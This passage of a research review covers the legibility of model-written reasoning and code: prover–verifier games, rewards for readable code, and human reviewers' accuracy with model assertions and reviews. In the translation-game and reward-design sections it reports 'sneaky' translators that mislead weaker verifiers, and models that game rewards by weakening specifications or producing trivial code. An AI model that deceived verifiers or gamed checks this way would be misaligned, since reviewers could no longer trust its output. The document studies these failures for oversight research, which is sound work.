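The high match rate mainly shows that the translator copied a number reliably, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. The comparison with the older game is also weak. Kirchner and colleagues' prover kept about three-quarters of the accuracy of training for correctness alone, whereas Kim and Lee's version, which changed several parts of the method and used much weaker models, kept only 39%. Kim and Lee also acknowledge that letting the older prover reason privately before writing its solution might have prevented much of the loss of accuracy.

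No people judged the translations, so it is unclear whether they were easier to check. Kim and Lee observe that the translations became shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver correctly calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gave the 42 and the 126, left out the addition, and ended with "Answer: 168".

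The sneaky translation of the same problem contained the same two steps but ended with 126. The steps therefore don't help a reader choose between the two answers, and if anything they lead more naturally to the wrong one. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a critical step that only a strong model can fill in. Most adults could supply the missing addition here, but they might not be able to fill in a missing step in a harder problem.

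This happened because "faithful" referred only to the final answer. The reward didn't require the translation to follow the solver's reasoning, or even to contain enough reasoning to reach the answer. A better test would hide the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a test like this, in which a second model has to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. Adding such a test to the translator's reward seems an obvious next step, although a strong second model could fill in missing steps too.

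### What would have to change for code

A translated program has no final number to copy. The translation succeeds if it behaves the same as the original, and a mistake in any line can change that behavior. If the original code is known to be correct, the game is simpler, because any equivalent rewrite is also correct. The faithful translator would write a readable, equivalent version, and the sneaky translator would write a readable version that behaves differently. The verifier would see the requirement and one of the two versions, and decide whether the code meets the requirement.

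For the power-of-two function, a sneaky translator might offer `bin(x).count("1") == 1`, which wrongly accepts −8. A small verifier would probably accept this code at first. Training on the example, labeled as wrong, would push the verifier to check how code handles negative numbers. The faithful translator would then do better with code that makes this handling obvious, such as a separate condition `x > 0`, which a human reviewer would also want.

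The weak point is the label, which would have to come from tests, fuzzing or a solver. If the check missed −8, it would label the `bin` version as correct. The verifier would learn to accept that version, and the faithful translator might even get a higher reward for it than for the correct one, because the `bin` version looks simpler. Training would then favor errors that the check can't detect.

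Decompiled code can pass all its tests and still behave differently from the original. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) compared decompiled functions with the originals on inputs generated by a fuzzer. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed all the tests supplied with three standard collections, 4.9% behaved differently on at least one new input. The rate was 13% for one model on one collection.

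One of the functions converts a position into coordinates within columns that are six units wide, except for the last, which is narrower. None of its ten tests reaches the last column. A model's tidy version used one variable for both widths and passed all ten tests, but it was right on only 70 of 100 new inputs. Two conventional decompilers produced ugly code that was right on all 100.

The readable versions could also hide security flaws. For 25 of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, the model LLM4Decompile produced code in which the crash that revealed the flaw no longer occurred. A reviewer checking that code for flaws in the original program could miss a real one.

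### Rewards for readable code

No published work seems to have trained a code translator against a weaker verifier in the way Kim and Lee describe. Several projects reward models for readable or well-structured code, but they differ in how much they do to keep the code's behavior unchanged.

Some training rewards don't check the code's behavior. *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (2024) trains a model to extract functions. The model earns points if its code has valid syntax, if it compiles, and if a tool recognizes it as the intended refactoring. A rewrite that met all three conditions would lose no points for returning the wrong result. *SK2Decompile* (2025), whose model merged the two column widths, rewards decompiled code for compiling and for using the right placeholder names, then trains a second stage to produce text similar to the original source.

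Others add correctness to the total, which lets good style make up for errors. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), each part of the reward ranges from 0 to 1:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

A well-formatted program that fails every test but gets full marks for quality scores 0.7, while one that passes every test but gets no marks for quality scores 0.5. The first is much worse for a reviewer, though few programs would be at either extreme.

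A safer design rewards readability only after the code passes a correctness check. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends making softer goals depend on correct execution where possible. The closest counterpart to a trained translator is the model in *D-LiFT* (Zou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which rewrites a decompiler's output to make it more readable. The reward function first checks that the result compiles, then uses symbolic execution to compare its behavior with the original program's, and only then scores its readability.

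Zou and colleagues show why the gate is needed. An ordinary decompiler had produced a function that retries a failed write and compares the error code with `0x16`, which is 22 in decimal. An OpenAI model gave everything clear names but replaced the number with `EBUSY`, the name for error 16, instead of `EINVAL`. This change meant that a write that failed because it was too large would no longer be retried with a smaller size. The wrong name is easier to read than `0x16`, and a reviewer would have little reason to question it. Before this training, models introduced errors into an average of 44.2% of the functions that the decompiler had got right.

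After training, the models improved 55.3% more functions than the same models did without it. But the score used to measure this was also the training reward, and its readability part came from two formulas, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a person would notice. When in use, D-LiFT also sensibly scores the decompiler's own output along with the models' versions and keeps the best, so a bad rewrite doesn't have to replace the original. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) has since adopted the same rule that only accurate code can earn credit for readability.

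Rewarding a model for passing a check is only as reliable as the check itself. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) gives the highest reward only to code that compiles and passes every test. In the fuzzing comparison, this system's output passed all the supplied tests for about 5% of the functions in the largest collection, but 9% of those (about seven functions) still behaved differently from the original. The rate is uncertain because the sample is so small, but including tests in the reward clearly didn't eliminate these errors.

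Models can also learn to score well on a measure of quality without writing better code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* uses program analysis to reward secure and maintainable code, for example code that states the types of its variables. Kadam found that relying on a single automatic signal of this kind invites gaming, and that some trained models had learned to produce trivial code. Kadam also ran experiments comparing training methods with a simpler approach, which generates several programs and keeps the best-ranked one. The training methods were clearly better only on the number of issues that the analyzers counted.

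Even a formal verifier doesn't prevent gaming if the model also writes the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lists ways a model could pass verification without writing correct code. It can weaken the required result until any program satisfies it, exclude difficult inputs, or add an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. For example, when specifying a function that returns the largest number in a list, a model could drop the requirement that the result be in the list. The training method therefore includes a separate audit that can override the verifier's result. When the task is to rewrite existing code, the original can serve as the specification, and the model doing the rewriting shouldn't be able to change it.

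### A verifier that asks questions about code

The closest experiment to a prover–verifier game on programs kept the code fixed and trained models to discuss it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) took Python solutions to programming problems and used GPT-4o-mini to insert a subtle bug into half of them. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and had to decide whether each program met its written specification.

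In the older game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that reaching an equilibrium in the original yes-or-no version of that game doesn't always produce a reliable proof system. They let the verifier ask questions over several turns instead, which in theory allows a weak verifier to check much harder claims. A code reviewer does something similar by asking what a function returns for −8 instead of reading a prepared summary.

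After eight rounds of training, the versions with several turns were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained to judge the code alone. Some of this advantage probably came from a weak baseline. The training used only the cases the verifier judged correctly, which made the lone verifier reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the question-and-answer versions changed little.

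The correction did reduce the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts, in every version of the game. That share matters more than average accuracy if somebody may be trying to get a bad program accepted. But nobody had trained GPT-4o-mini to hide the bugs it inserted, and a version of the same model made all the judgments. The experiment also didn't test whether a person could reach better verdicts on unfamiliar code by questioning a model about it.

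## What reviewers gain from rewritten and explained code

With a model's help, reviewers could work faster, understand more of the code, find more bugs, or feel more confident in their verdicts. They can gain one of these without the others, and extra confidence is useful only if accuracy rises too. So far, experiments with programmers show clearer effects on confidence and on where people look than on how many bugs they find.

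### Judging a model's claims about code

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions to describe what the functions return, and about half were wrong. The programmers had to say which assertions were correct.

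The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if half the assertions a team receives are wrong, about 59% of the ones its reviewers approve will be correct. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not their answers were correct, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. With the variables renamed, the wrong assertion about it was:

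```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and result.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. But the assertion collects both 1s from the first list, gets `[1, 1]`, and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this wrong assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Across all the functions, people took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one, so they may have made many of their mistakes by stopping too early.

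Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Kaufman and Murali had predicted that comments would help, but they found no significant improvement in accuracy, even when a comment matched its assertion exactly. People also took longer with an exact comment (about 115 seconds, compared with 94 without one).

People who saw comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions were significantly less accurate than people who saw exact comments, and more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). They were also less accurate than people who saw no comment (54.3%, compared with 62.7%), though that difference may be due to chance.

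Explanations may still be useful for opaque code. The functions behind these results were short and readable, and each comment explained the assertion rather than the function. An explanation can help more when the reader can't follow the code at all, but that reader is also less able to notice when the explanation is wrong.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. The programmers did best when they could match each part of an assertion with a part of the function's description. Of the 12 answers that involved intuition, 7 were wrong. This suggests that a model should explain code as a list of separate conditions, so that a reviewer can compare each one with the requirement.

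### Starting from a model's review

A model can also give the reviewer a list of possible problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted problems. Developers reviewed one program from scratch, another starting from GPT-4's comments, and a third starting from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as a model's work.

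| Starting point | Planted problems reported | Average time | Different lines commented on, all reviews | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 42 minutes | 484 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 56 minutes | 371 | 3.7 |
| Complete list | Usually 100% | 57 minutes | 407 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and mostly looked at the lines it had flagged. The model seems to have replaced part of their own search.

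The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant, and with 24 reviews per condition the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Most of the planted problems concerned structure or documentation rather than wrong behavior. A current model would find many more problems than GPT-4 did, so its list would be closer to the complete one. But even the complete list didn't save time, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code.

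Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code before reading the model's review. This order saves no time, but it keeps the reviewer's search independent of the model's.

Explanations may affect trust more than decisions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to accept code changes after seeing an AI recommendation with one of three levels of explanation. More explanation increased their trust in the tool, but participants who trusted it more were no more likely to follow its advice. The study does not show how explanations affect people when the advice is wrong, the case that matters most for catching bugs.

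Several other studies measured only preferences or expectations. Developers at a Swedish company mostly preferred reviews that a model had started, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), 63% of 43 software professionals expected a prototype review tool to reduce their effort. These answers are useful to tool designers, but they aren't evidence that the tools help reviewers find bugs.

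There is no clear sign that AI has eased reviewers' workload in practice either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, and the 82% who had used AI to review code were slightly more likely than the rest to report difficulty with the volume of reviews. This is only a correlation, and people with too much to review may be more willing to try AI.

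### Reading compiled programs with a model's help

The experiment closest to the problem of hard-to-read code used compiled programs, which have lost their names and comments. Basque, Doria and colleagues (*Decompiling the Synergy*, 2026) recruited 24 novice and 24 expert reverse engineers, people who work out what a program does without its source code. Each studied two programs of 26 functions in a decompiler and explained how to get a secret file out of each. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they could ask a model to summarize functions, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions.

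The researchers scored each written answer from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent. With a model's help, novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (98% before rounding), which brought them level with the experts, whose rate didn't change significantly. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives their rate without help as 0.06. The measure also combines speed with comprehension, so a novice could double their rate by writing the same answer in half the time.

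With a model, experts spent much less time on four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as a common text encoding. But they spent much more time on two functions written specially for the program, and a lot of opaque code is more like those two.

Misunderstandings appeared in ten of the 48 answers written with a model's help and ten of the 48 written without it, but the kinds of error differed. The model's suggestions led three people to report a vulnerability that didn't exist, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function. People who more often asked the model to look for vulnerabilities also tended to score lower. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much better at finding real vulnerabilities, but a confidently stated false alarm would still waste a reviewer's time.

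Participants who named and commented more of the code themselves understood the programs better, but names and comments that the model added were not associated with better understanding. Asking for a summary and then choosing a name for the function was also associated with better results. People who already understand a function find it easier to name, so the naming may not have caused the understanding. Still, a reviewer loses little by reading the model's summary and then naming the function.

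### Code the reviewer did not write

A model's rewrite is new to everyone on the team. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how unfamiliarity with code affects people's ability to find bugs in it. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with a model's help, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted bugs in all three methods and asked the participants to find them.

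| Code | Planted bugs found |
|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% |
| Written with a model | 80% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% |

The participants also worked about 20% faster on code they had written. Part of this advantage probably came from memory, since a changed operator stands out to someone who remembers typing the original. But even in short, ordinary methods, people missed a third of the bugs when the code was new to them. A reviewer given a perfect rewrite of opaque code would be in roughly the same position, because the code would be clear but still new to them.

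*Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites older experiments in which small confusing patterns raised people's error rates by as much as 60%. Removing such patterns should therefore reduce mistakes, at least with small pieces of code. How much it helps depends on the reader. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), Zi, Li and colleagues asked 32 students in a first programming course to predict the output of model-written solutions to introductory exercises. The students succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks.

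No published experiment seems to have compared how well reviewers find bugs in opaque code when given a rewrite, an explanation, both or neither. *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers* (2026) is related but concerns novices' comprehension. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 reverse engineers voted on which version of some decompiled code helped them most. The least experienced benefited most by this measure, but the votes don't show whether they understood the code correctly.

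A good test would mix correct opaque functions with versions that contain a subtle bug, because if all the code were buggy, a reviewer who rejected everything would look excellent. Some of the rewrites and explanations should also be wrong. The test could include the power-of-two rewrite that wrongly accepts −8, for example, and count how many reviewers notice. The human test of the prover–verifier game gives some reason for optimism, though it used school mathematics problems.

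### Models as stand-ins for human readers

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers would like models to judge whether a refactoring improved code. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed two models the before and after versions of 146 refactored Java methods from real projects and asked which version was clearer and easier to maintain. ChatGPT 5-mini chose the refactored version in 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout in 82.9%. The researchers count these percentages as rates of agreement with human reviewers.

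But the human verdict favored the refactored version in every pair, and the prompt seems to have always put that version second. If so, a program that always answered "the second one" would have scored 100%, and some of the agreement could come from a preference for whichever version comes second. Showing that a model shares people's taste would require a sample that includes refactorings people disliked.

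The two models also agreed with each other less than the paper suggests. It reports a kappa of 0.73, which would be substantial agreement. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The models gave the same answer for 115 of the 146 pairs, or 78.8%. Since both nearly always chose the refactored version, they would have agreed on about 76.6% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.09. ChatGPT preferred the original in nine pairs and Llama preferred it in five, and no pair was in both groups.

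*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) also gives a more basic reason to doubt that a strong model can stand in for a human reader. The study gave nine models the two compiled programs that Basque and colleagues had used. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both about as well as the best human participants. Most open-weight models did better with the original source code than with the decompiled version, but the study detected no significant change in the frontier models.

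Each comparison used only five runs, so a small benefit could have been missed. But if a model understands code about equally well with and without its names, the model's success is weak evidence that a person could follow the code. A weaker model may be a better test reader, for much the same reason that the prover–verifier game uses a small verifier. Even then, *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* notes that models don't benefit from formatting meant for people, so they may find different things difficult than people do.

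### Whether code still needs human readers

If frontier models can manage without readable code, why should anyone produce it? Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026) that readable code will disappear. Models write tidy code today because they learned from human code. Chess and Go programs also imitated people at first, but after training against themselves they began to play moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects models that optimize their code to likewise find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly".

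Programs would then resemble physical objects, whose behavior people can test but whose inner workings are very hard to examine. AI tools would verify that the code is correct, fast and safe. If something broke, a team could ask the model that wrote the code to analyze or change it, so maintenance would not require comments or clear structure. Human reviewers would only test what the program does and decide which tools to trust.

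Other programmers expect something similar. In *What I believe about the future of software development*, Ball (2026) predicts that people will soon be unable to find a bug in a model's code in any reasonable time, and that most remaining bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing. In *The end of programming*, Dix (2026) describes how one developer directed AI agents that translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days, adding more than a million lines. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 175 working days to read them, even if every line were clear.

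For short programs with a clear requirement, the evidence already supports Ball. When Farrag asked models only for a verdict, they wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs, fewer than when they also had to explain and fix the code. The published figures imply that they caught about 99% of the buggy programs. Kaufman and Murali's programmers, working with similar functions, caught only half of the wrong assertions. The tasks differed, but a person reading such code after a current model would probably add little.

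Shavit's comparisons are less convincing for whole systems. A chess program can improve without anyone understanding its moves because the rules determine who won, but no such rule determines whether a payroll program did what the company needed. A few measurements of a beam can support a prediction about its strength because physical objects tend to behave similarly in similar conditions. A program can handle an input of −7 correctly and −8 incorrectly, so a few tests are weaker evidence of how it will handle other inputs.

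Optimized code also doesn't have to be unreadable. Developers choose what to reward, and the prover–verifier experiments suggest that rewarding checkable answers can keep them readable, with some loss of accuracy. Shavit may well be right that many companies won't accept that loss.

Oertel and colleagues give the main reason to put effort into understanding the code, which is that developers must be able to step in when a model fails. If they don't understand the system by then, they have to learn it under pressure and lose the time the model saved earlier. Researchers call the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand "cognitive debt". In the experiment, participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well.

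The strength of this argument depends on how often models fail in ways that other models can't repair. Such failures are becoming rarer, but those that remain are likely to be the hard ones, and a team can't learn a million lines of code during an outage. Clear code might also help the models themselves. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* cites research that found that structure and clarity improve models' performance, although Doria and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models now gain little.

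Even when code is readable, nobody will read all of a program's essential part if that takes months. Readability then matters mainly for the parts people choose to read.

### Reviewing the specification instead

A middle position is for people to review a statement of what the code should do while machines check the code itself. Kaufman and Murali describe several such proposals, in which models write assertions, tests or formal specifications for developers to approve. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, accepts unreadable code as long as a model can explain it to a person. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, says that people needn't read every line, but that every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to release it.

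This position fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The result is far easier to state than to prove, so people needed to read only 24 lines and the definitions behind them. Sorting is similar, since "the same items in increasing order" describes the correct output of every sorting algorithm, however obscure.

A specification helps reviewers much less when the code is a payroll program. The specification has to include every tax rule and exception, because they are essential complexity, so it could be about as long as a well-written program. Somebody would still have to read all the rules. If the specification is in formal logic, fewer people will be able to read it than could read the code.

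Even a short specification can be harder to read than the code it describes. For example, the function that returns the shared elements of two lists uses two plain loops that most programmers could follow, but the wrong assertion about it is a single dense line, and 90% of the programmers who saw it missed the error. Huntley's version has a similar weakness, because the comments in that experiment didn't improve people's judgment, and incomplete comments made them more confident.

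Another option is to direct reviewers to the code where their reading is most likely to matter. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that mark the riskiest files and lines. The company argues that a reviewer usually knows which parts of a colleague's work to distrust, whereas a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. Such tools seem necessary for changes of thousands of lines, but the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study rarely looked beyond the lines a model had flagged. If the marks miss a bug, reviewers will probably miss it too, so it would be wise to have them also read a few unmarked parts chosen at random.

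When the rules a program implements are the hard part, as with tax rules, the most readable specification may be a plain, slow program. People who know the rules could review it, and a proof of equivalence would show that the fast program gives the same results.
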